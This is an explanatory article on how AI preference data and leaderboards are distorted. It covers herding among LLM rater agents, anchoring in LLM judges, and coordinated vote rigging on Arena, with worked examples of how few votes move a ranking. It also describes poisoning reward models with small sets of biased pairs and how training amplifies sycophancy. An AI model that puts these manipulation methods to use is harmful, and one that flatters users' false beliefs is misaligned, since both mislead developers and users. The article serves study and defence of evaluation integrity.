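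Using different chatbots would help only partly, because their answers can still be more like each other's than like people's. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's interpretations of the themes matched each other with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 against those of unaided people.

### Do AI raters herd?

Developers often replace human raters with language models, so it matters whether the models influence one another's votes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this in October 2026 by repeating Music Lab, the experiment with parallel music markets, using 13 models and 168,480 AI agents.

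The agents chose among 48 new songs, which the researchers had generated so that none could be in any model's training data. Each agent received a short description of a person, including age, country and favorite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 each. In half of the influence worlds, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other half, they saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top (strong influence).

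To measure how far influence moved a world from independent judgment, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

p is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, and q is its share when they don't. The result is 0 if p and q are equal for every song. For two songs that agents like equally, a 75–25 split gives 0.13 and a 95–5 split gives 0.49.

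Every model diverged significantly from its independent choices. The average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that did not reason step by step before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

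More capable models generally herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a broad index of ability and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Ability was correlated with reasoning, size and training methods, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these reduced herding. Most of the models were at least a year old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may well herd less.

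The gap between people and AI depends heavily on the measure, and "nine times" is the least favorable to AI of several possible comparisons. Unpredictability was a little over twice as high among models without reasoning as among people. It was only modestly higher on average among reasoning models, and three of them fell slightly below people under strong influence. Influence also increased inequality between songs less among reasoning models than among people.

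### Whether AI herds correct themselves

Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction, which checks whether later choices follow independent taste more closely than earlier ones. People's later choices did so in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the AI agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence. Even the models that herded least did not reliably correct themselves.

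In some models, the first few agents greatly influenced the result. In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, songs' shares of recommendations from the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares from all later agents. The final shares had a correlation of only 0.12 with the independent ones. The first 30 agents therefore largely determined the result, which had little to do with the songs the model preferred on its own.

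Among people under weak influence, the first 30 participants' choices predicted later choices poorly (a correlation of 0.32), while independent taste predicted the final result well (0.74). Noise probably explains part of this contrast. Music Lab's visitors downloaded little more than one song each, so 30 of them produced perhaps 35 downloads spread over 48 songs, whereas 30 AI agents could make up to 120 recommendations. But noise can't explain Gemma's result, because it would weaken the correlation with the first agents, not strengthen it.

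The human figures come from the original 2006 experiment, where the task differed from the agents' in several ways. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could try as many songs as they liked, but agents had to pick exactly four. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human results a qualitative benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is still necessary.

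List position may make people look more prone to herding than they are. When songs were listed in random order, people strongly preferred those near the top, but most models did not, so position probably explains more of the human result under strong influence than of the models' result. The researchers infer that the true gap between people and AI under strong influence may be more than fourfold.

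The four-song limit also matters when AI models are used to label preferences. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four under strong influence, the average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. A judge that compares two answers reads both, so popularity can't affect which answers it considers. That should weaken the effect further, but the popularity counts could still affect which answer it prefers.

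An experiment suggests that AI judges tend to give lower grades when they are shown an earlier low score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4, the mark for acceptance. Seven of the eight gave lower grades than they did without this information. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, and the share of texts that Claude accepted dropped by 22 percentage points.

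Whether the judges saw an earlier score seemed to matter more than what the score was, at least in the models the researchers examined more closely. The judges may therefore have partly inferred that a text needing revision was probably poor, rather than moving toward a particular number. The effect was weakest for reviews of computer code. This would fit the idea that judges rely less on an earlier verdict when they can check the answer, but with only five texts of each type, the evidence is weak.

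Kapetanovic and colleagues also used a company's classification data, with human labels as the reference. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the judge switched to it in about 10% of the cases it otherwise got right. A warning to disregard the earlier label improved accuracy in this test. In the grading test, neither the same kind of warning nor asking the model to reason step by step reduced the overall effect.

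## How can a coordinated group shift preference votes?

Members of a coordinated group choose the result before they vote, whereas raters who copy a tally or share a forum's tastes are usually still trying to give an honest answer. Researchers have mostly studied coordinated voting in arenas, where anyone can vote, part of the data is public and a high rank is worth money. Companies advertise their arena rankings, and outsiders can profit from them too. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?*, a blog post by Castle, which sells bot detection, describes a betting market that will pay out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon on December 31, 2026.

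Arena's users write the prompts and vote on the answers, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a group could manipulate the votes, the prompts or the list of competing models. Only manipulating the votes requires anyone to lie about which answer is better.

### Votes on other models

A group that wants to promote model A can vote for A whenever it appears, but Arena has hundreds of models, so A rarely appears. The group can also help A by voting in matchups between A's competitors, because Bradley–Terry rankings follow the Borda count.

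Suppose there are three models, and each pair gets 100 votes:

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 50 | |
| A against C | 60 | | 40 |
| B against C | | 65 | 35 |
| Total | 110 | 115 | 75 |

B is in first place. Now suppose that six people who preferred B's answers to C's vote for C anyway. B's total falls to 109 while A still has 110, so A takes first place, although nobody changed a vote that involved A. The six votes are 2% of the total. (With equally many votes per pair, the Bradley–Terry scores put the models in the same order as these totals.)

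Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested vote rigging in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. They added 20,000 rigged votes, at first under conditions ideal for the attackers, who knew which model had written each answer, with nobody else voting. Attackers who cheated only when their chosen model appeared raised it by about 4 places on average, while those who rigged every vote raised it by about 10. Even when the chosen model appeared in none of the new comparisons, rigged votes on the other models raised it by 5 or 6 places.

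Attackers would do worse in practice because the models are anonymous. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the comparisons, the gain from rigging every vote fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6. Even 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place. They also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models, in which the attackers had to guess which model had written each answer. The average gain was about 5 places for attackers who had the past votes and about 3 for those who had only the public scores.

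Keeping models anonymous makes manipulation harder but does not fully prevent it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could identify the model behind a reply more than 95% of the time.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can also promote a model by changing the mix of prompts that the ranking is based on, even if every vote is honest. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of Hungarian prompts and 45% of all others. If 5% of prompts are in Hungarian, A wins about 46% of its comparisons with B. If the group writes enough Hungarian prompts to raise their share to 25%, A wins about 51%.

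Fleisig and colleagues simulated coordinated voting using about 100,000 public arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. The largest gain was 15 places, with Reka Core rising from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts. In some cases, 500 added prompts were enough to change a model's rank. Language was only a convenient way to divide the prompts. When the researchers divided them by characteristics such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity, the largest gain was 14 places.

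These gains may be too high, because the researchers copied old votes instead of collecting new ones. They considered any language with at least 20 comparisons. A model that won 15 of 20 may have been lucky, and copying those results thousands of times would make them look like strong evidence of skill. The gains tended to be larger when a model's best language had fewer comparisons, which is what luck would produce. But models may also really differ more in rare languages, and only new votes could separate the two explanations.

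### Extra models

Adding a model can change the order of the others, again without any dishonest votes. Suppose a model D joins the original table and loses to A by 80 votes to 20 and to B by 70 to 30. A now has 190 wins and B has 185, so A moves into first place. B is as good as it was before, but A beats D by a wider margin than B does.

Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model most helped a target model, and the target rose by up to 15 places. Most gains were much smaller, and the average was 2.7 places. They assumed that each copy would get the same results as the original, but real voters would not reproduce those results exactly.

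Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model 45 places, the largest rise in the study, without any dishonest votes. But only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under this combined attack.

Rankings can also shift without coordination. In the real data, including or excluding one family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places relative to one another. Part of this was noise, because removing the same number of random votes also changed some ranks. But for 38% of the models, including or excluding a single competitor caused a bigger rise than removing random votes did.

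### How many votes would it take?

Published estimates of how many votes it takes to shift a model's ranking range from hundreds to tens of thousands. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how far they wanted to move the model.

| Simulation | Past votes | Rigged votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues, small gains | about 100,000 | under 2,000 | 2–3 places |
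| Fleisig and colleagues, largest gain | about 100,000 | up to 10,000 | 20 places |
| Min and colleagues, ideal conditions | about 1.7 million | 20,000 | about 10 places on average |

In these simulations, both teams assumed that the attackers knew which models they were judging. Fleisig and colleagues got their best result by calculating before each vote which choice would most help the target model. With this method, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places and eight could enter the top five. Models between second and fourth place were harder to move.

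Min and colleagues promoted models that started at about 92nd place on average, so a gain of ten places left them far from the top. They write in their abstract that "hundreds" of rigged votes can improve a ranking, which is plausible for a model just behind its nearest rival, but they used 20,000 for their main results.

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack takes roughly a thousand votes, a figure they checked on an offline copy of the arena. Min and colleagues point out that this counts only the comparisons in which the attackers believe they have spotted their target model. Counting the comparisons needed to find it as well, the same method takes more than 10,000 to raise a low-ranked model by one place and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

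Larger arenas are harder to manipulate because attackers need more votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original and found that the same percentage of rigged votes gave about the same gain. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes. This is a rough guess, because 5 million is 25 times the largest dataset they tested. It also assumes the attackers' votes are spread over the whole ranking.

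A new model's score is much easier to shift than the total number of votes suggests. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more. Suppose a new model has won 500 of its first 1,000 comparisons and a group adds 50 false wins. If its opponents' scores stay the same, the model gains about 17 points on Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Near the top, that can move it up several places. In early 2026, the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. If the new model appeared in one comparison in 50, the group would have to go through about 2,500 comparisons to cast its 50 votes.

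Even fewer votes can change the order of two nearly tied models. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed the top-ranked model by removing two of 57,477 votes. Their study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), found that rankings for vision, web design and search were similarly fragile. The researchers used the full dataset to choose which two votes to remove, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. But when two models are this close, anyone who can add a few votes has a good chance of deciding their order.

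### Entering the same model twice

A company can also submit several copies of its own model. Each copy collects its own votes, so the copies end up with slightly different scores by chance, and the company can advertise the highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this to holding extra lottery tickets. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

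Hays and colleagues tested this by simulating honest votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places when the researchers added a single copy. The gains were larger in rankings with few votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts. With unlimited votes, identical copies would get identical scores and the advantage would disappear. By contrast, adding model D in the earlier example would help A however many votes the site collected.

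Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that this was ordinary statistical noise, since the error margins overlapped. With margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, if these are the usual 95% margins. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that may choose the higher score benefits from that noise.

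### The dispute over private testing

The experiment was part of a broader complaint that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

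Both sides have commercial interests here. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

They also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues gave two simulation estimates in different parts of the paper: about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated versions differ in quality, and that the estimates depend on this choice. Arena itself estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It called such boosts "minimal", but with scores spaced as they were in early 2026, 11 points would move a model up about four places near the top of the leaderboard.

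The two sides are partly describing different effects. Some of the gain is luck, which new votes will correct. But if the versions really differ, the company can also keep the one that arena users like best, and new votes will not remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, though noise may explain part of the difference. Arena considers such selection useful because a good test should help companies find their best model. I think that is reasonable if the ranking is meant to show what arena users like, but less so if readers take it as a measure of general quality.

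The complaint about unequal data is also less clear-cut because the share going to open models depends on which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%. Singh and colleagues separately gave 29.7% for models that anyone can download but that are not fully open source. Including these brings their figure for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

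*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the value of arena data by training a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters. The experiment also tested fine-tuning on arena data in general and didn't isolate the value of the votes, so it doesn't show how a group of dishonest voters would affect a trained model.

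Dominguez, in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes between training on the test's own questions, which is clearly cheating, and training for the kind of task it measures. Training on arena votes to please users is the second kind. He sees a problem if only a few companies have enough data to do it.

The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, kept the claim about private testing. Arena's 2026 rules still let companies test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. When a company releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but the company can still choose the version that voters liked best.

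### From votes to training labels

A vote that changes a ranking does not necessarily change how any model behaves. For that, a developer has to train on it. A ranking combines all of a model's votes into one score, while a reward model learns from each prompt and the two answers to it. The same manipulation can therefore do different kinds of damage:

| What the group does | Effect on a ranking | Effect on training labels |
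|---|---|---|
| Votes dishonestly | Favors the chosen model | Some labels name the worse answer as the better one |
| Chooses prompts selectively | Favors models that do well on them | Labels are honest, but some subjects are overrepresented |
| Adds models | Changes the order of existing models | Labels are honest, but more answers come from the added models |

In the Borda example, six people who preferred B's answers voted for C's to help A in the ranking. Used as training data, the same votes would train a reward model to score C's answers above B's, which would not necessarily help A. A group that wanted to influence training would therefore vote for a type of answer, whichever model wrote it.

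A coordinated group might need fewer votes if it concentrates them on one subject. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 200 concern a particular medicine, and in 40% of those 200, honest raters prefer the answer that recommends it. If a group adds 200 votes that all favor the medicine, recorded support rises to 70%. The false votes make up only 0.2% of the dataset but half of the labels on that subject. The effect on the reward model may be smaller, since it also learns from labels about other medicines.

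Arena votes can be used in training. Under its rules, Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Arena's *How It Works* says that community feedback "directly influences" how companies develop new models. Neither statement shows that a particular developer trains on the votes, since a developer could also learn from the prompts or pick the best-scoring version. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, a company profile, gives a more direct but secondhand example. It reports that Arena used more than 5 million votes to train its own product Max, which chooses a model to answer each prompt.

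Arena also publishes some of its votes, and anyone can train on those. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names are visible do not affect the ranking, but the site still collects them for research. A developer who uses arena data should therefore check where each vote came from, because a dataset may include votes that the ranking excludes.

Feedback inside a chatbot can become training data too. A user's choice between two answers is already a preference label, but a developer has to convert a thumbs-up, for example by training a model to predict which answers will get one, or by pairing a liked answer with a disliked answer to the same prompt.

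A group that wanted to bias this feedback would know which model it was using, because the product's name is on the screen. Its members could also influence what the answers were about by writing the prompts. But the company can see far more about each account than outsiders can, and it doesn't have to use all the feedback it receives. We can't estimate from the arena simulations how many false ratings such an attack would need, because they measured changes in rankings, not in trained models.

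### Has anyone done it?

Few cases of groups rigging arena votes appear to have been publicly confirmed. The vote-rigging studies show what attackers could do, but the researchers kept false votes off the live site. An anonymous forum user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by rigging the arena and betting on the result. Arena disputed that the method would have got past its defenses, and the public exchange did not establish whether the votes had counted.

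The clearest documented case of a company taking advantage of an arena involved no false votes. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The original score was therefore for a different model from the one people could download. The operators promised to test the version Meta had released to the public and said they were changing their rules.

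There is much stronger evidence of fake voting on forums, which also supply training labels. Castle reports that in July 2026 Reddit said it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. That figure shows how common attempts are, but not how many fake votes survive or how many were on posts that developers use for training. It includes votes from individuals using automated accounts as well as from organized groups.

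Corrections can also come too late. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song and moved it from first to fourth place on its daily US chart, but a betting market had already paid out on the original result. Nobody has shown that the bettors were responsible for the artificial streams. Similarly, a dataset of forum votes will keep any fake votes that the forum removes after the data is copied.

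Paid raters earn nothing by promoting a model unless somebody bribes them, but they can save time by sharing answers or accounts. The married couple who passed tasks back and forth on a Microsoft platform did something similar without trying to change the result. A larger group could do this systematically, and the developer would see many accounts agreeing with one another. Vendors and their customers publish so little that outsiders can't estimate how often this happens.

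## How much of the distortion reaches the reward model?

Biased votes change a chatbot only if they first change the reward model's scores. The size of that change depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same direction. Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error, but in one experiment, about 100 pairs slanted toward lists in a dataset of 71,600 gave a reward model a clear preference for lists.

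### Random errors and shared errors

If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits this score gap:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 55% of raters prefer A when they judge independently, a gap of 0.20. If 40% of the raters then stop reading and toss a coin, which is how *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models careless raters, support for A falls to 53% and the gap to 0.12. On a pair where 80% of careful raters prefer the better answer, the same carelessness reduces support to 68% and the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. The gaps shrink by 40% and 46%, but the better answer stays ahead in both pairs, and the clear preference still produces a much larger gap than the slight one.

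Visible votes can instead widen the gap. If they raise support for A from 55% to 80%, the gap grows from 0.20 to 1.39. If an early vote for B lowered support for A to 20%, the gap would be −1.39, and A and B would also be ranked in the wrong order.

Several experiments have tested the effect of random errors by corrupting labels on purpose. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models, whatever their size, stayed accurate when a substantial share of labels were randomly flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 80%, and replacing half lowered it to 76%.

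Accuracy measures only how often a reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, so it can stay high while the gap between the two scores shrinks. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both accuracy and the gap using Anthropic's preference data. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In a small model, the average gap halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, while in a model with 2 billion parameters this took about 33%. Wu also mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated labels. People discovered the bug only months after the release, by looking through the data, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

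Herding probably causes more errors on close pairs, where a few early votes can most easily reverse the winner. Wu therefore also swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and, separately, the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a near tie should do little harm. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. If the result holds for other datasets, experiments with random flips overstate how robust reward models are to herded votes.

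Some shared errors do almost no harm, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in how raters used the rating scale, and accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, close to the 84% without the shift. This is presumably because raters who all exaggerate in the same way still rank the answers correctly.

### How further training uses a false gap

The developer next trains the language model on these scores. Call the strength of the penalty for moving away from its original behavior λ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that at the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/λ). If the model originally gives A and B equally often, the result is:

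| Penalty λ | Share of A with the true gap of 0.20 | Share of A with the false gap of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |

When λ is 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, the model exaggerates even an honest majority, and with the false gap it almost never gives B. Real training only approximates this optimum.

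The formula also shows why random error is easier to correct for than herding. If random errors halve every gap, the developer can halve λ and get exactly the same model. But no choice of λ can compensate for herding that has inflated some gaps and not others.

A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so inflating a gap does harm when it puts an answer above a better one. Suppose a third answer, C, should score 0.80 above B, and therefore 0.60 above A. If visible votes inflate A's lead over B to 1.39, A scores higher than C and is selected instead.

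When a reward model chooses from more answers, its false preferences are more likely to affect the choice. Suppose 10% of a model's answers open with a joke, and the reward model overrates jokes so much that it scores any answer with one above every answer without one. The chosen answer will then open with a joke 34% of the time when the reward model chooses from 4 answers, and 81% of the time when it chooses from 16.

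Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of amplification happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Light training makes sycophancy more common if the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average score than its correcting ones. Under heavier training, the average no longer reliably predicts the effect, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many poor ones. In their computational experiments, such score gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every setup tested.

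In Wu's best-of-N test, reward models chose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers no better than random picks. Its own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would believe the selection was working. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels judged quality, so the test doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

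### Biases a reward model can learn

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers, but not who voted first. Herding on earlier pairs can therefore affect the scores of new answers only if the answers it favored share some feature of their text, such as length, format, a confident tone or a community's sense of humor.

In two hypothetical forums, 55% of voters would prefer the funnier answer if they judged alone, but the answer that gets the first vote always finishes with 80%, so any single thread looks equally lopsided in both. In one forum, the first voter is a random member. The funny answer gets the first vote in 55% of threads and finishes with 80%, and in the other 45% it finishes with 20%. Its average support is 53%, so a reward model trained on many threads learns a gap of about 0.12, the same as with the coin-tossing raters above. In the other forum, the first voter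 always prefers the funny answer, so its average support is 80% and the gap is 1.39.

Whether herding produces a learnable bias thus depends on what decides the early lead:

| Source of the early lead | What the reward model could learn |
|---|---|
| Voters arrive in a random order | Little, because the errors mostly cancel |
| The first voters share a taste | That taste, in exaggerated form |
| Quick replies collect the first votes | Features of quick replies, such as brevity |
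| Raters see an AI model's suggested winner | Whatever style that model favors |
| A coordinated group votes first | Features of the answers the group promotes |

Arbitrary errors can still do some harm. If a lucky comment appears in 49 training pairs, as SHP's rules allow, the reward model may learn that comment's quirks. Noise can also push a model toward simple features. In Wu's experiment, swapping half the labels raised the correlation between an answer's score and its length from 0.16 to 0.39, although labels that random contain no information about quality.

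There is good evidence that reward models learn quirks from forum data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven language models as reward models on SHP's votes from a legal advice forum. They compared two copies of the same answer, one of which began with the added sentence "I am a woman." A reward model built on Llama 2 preferred the copy with the added sentence 98.8% of the time. When the sentence came before the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from 79%.

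The language models preferred different personal statements before they were trained on SHP votes and similar ones afterward, so the data, rather than the original model, was probably the main cause of the final preferences. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where a chatbot wrote the answers, generally preferred answers without an added statement.

It is less clear what the forum voters had rewarded. The Llama 2 model also preferred "I am a man." to no added sentence, so it may have learned that voters like personal replies. But that wouldn't explain why it chose the woman's version over the man's about 90% of the time. Kumar and colleagues had no votes from people who couldn't see the scores, so they couldn't tell whether herding had strengthened the preference.

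*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven reward models gave to answers on opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models varied in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Some groups' opinions therefore fit the rewards consistently better than others'. This could come from the raters or from the models' earlier training text, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

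Learnable errors can also get past filters designed to remove random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on preference labels, 10% to 40% of which were wrong. Some errors were random, while others depended on features such as how similar two movements were. A leading method for filtering out random errors did much worse in some of the feature-dependent settings, and methods with no filter beat it in most of them. But for a walking robot, one kind of feature-dependent error was easier to filter than random error. The experiment didn't involve language or human raters.

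### How a few biased pairs changed a reward model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model. They first looked for signs of format bias in existing data. In about 50,000 arena comparisons, 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the rejected ones contained a list, while 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. These differences alone don't prove a bias, since better answers might contain lists more often.

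The researchers introduced the bias themselves. From 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, they removed the examples that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that format and labeled the formatted answer as better. After training a reward model on this mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

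| Added pairs | Share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bold and list columns come from separate experiments. Adding about 1,000 list pairs raised the preference for lists only a little further, to 79.5%.

Herded votes would probably need to make up more of the data to have this effect. The added pairs differed only in format, and none of the other pairs contradicted them, so the pattern was unusually clear. On a real forum, a formatted answer also differs in content, and some voters will prefer the plain one. The test also shows the direction of the bias but not its size. A reward model that gave lists a tiny bonus could score the list higher in every pair with identical content and still score a much better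 answer without a list above one with a list.

The bias was large enough to affect later training, however. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text and trained it with a reward model that had learned both biases:

| Language model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% |
| One round of direct preference optimization | 4% | 45% |
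| Three rounds, with new answers each time | 27% | 56% |
| PPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 23% | 47% |

The methods that kept scoring the model's newest answers increased bold text the most. With these methods, the model can learn what the reward model scores highly and produce more of it, and adding bold text is easier than improving the content.

The researchers did not run the same training with a reward model that had no added pairs. They do report that another team's model, which had the same starting point and a reward model without the added pairs, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can apparently contain enough format bias to produce a large increase, so the rise from 0.4% to 27% can't be attributed entirely to the added pairs.

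Best-of-N had a smaller effect. With a different version of Llama 3, which already used a lot of formatting, choosing the best of up to 256 answers raised the share of answers with bold text from 43% to 52% and the share with lists from 57% to 64%.

To remove a learned formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists, but this discarded 57% of their data and made the reward model less accurate. A better method trained two scores together, steered the effect of formatting into one of them, and used the other as the reward. That reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. But the method depends on counting bold words or list items, and forum users' preference for confident legal advice would be much harder to count.

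### Tracing a bias to individual labels

With a small set of trusted comparisons, a developer can look for harmful labels without a formula for the bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with a statistical tool that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. (They are a different team from the Min and colleagues who studied vote rigging.) The method has four steps:

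1. Train the reward model on all the labels.
2. Collect a small set of comparisons whose labels you trust.
3. For each training label, estimate whether giving it more weight would raise or lower the model's error on the trusted set.
4. Review the labels that would raise the error most.

Step 3 would take far too long if the developer had to retrain the model for every label. The influence function approximates the answer:

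influence of a label = −v · H⁻¹g

Here g describes how the error on that label changes as the model's internal settings change, and v describes the same for the trusted set. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains those settings. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set. Even this calculation is slow for a large model, so the researchers compressed the measurements for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours and the remaining calculation took about 92 seconds.

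The first test of the method used 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, with 6.6% flipped to favor longer answers. The trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter. The method ranked a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, with 4.2% of the labels flipped to favor sycophantic answers, it did so 71% of the time. Other ways of spotting unusual labels reached about 60% at best.

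By the researchers' figures, finding 80% of the 984 labels flipped for length would still mean checking about 5,500 labels, some 4,700 of which had not been flipped. Finding the same share of labels flipped for sycophancy would mean checking about half the dataset.

The labels ranked as most harmful are a better place to look for errors than a random sample. Four people reviewed the 100 labels that the length test ranked as most harmful in the original Anthropic data, with no labels flipped, without knowing which answer the original rater had chosen. They judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Among 100 randomly chosen labels, they judged 13 wrong. For the sycophancy test, 55 of the labels ranked most harmful were judged wrong, compared with 33 of the randomly chosen ones.

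"Wrong" here means that the reviewers disagreed with the original rater, and two of the four reviewers were authors of the study. But they reviewed both groups of labels blind, so the difference between 47 and 13 is good evidence that the method finds questionable labels. It doesn't show why the original raters chose as they did, so some of the 47 may be ordinary mistakes.

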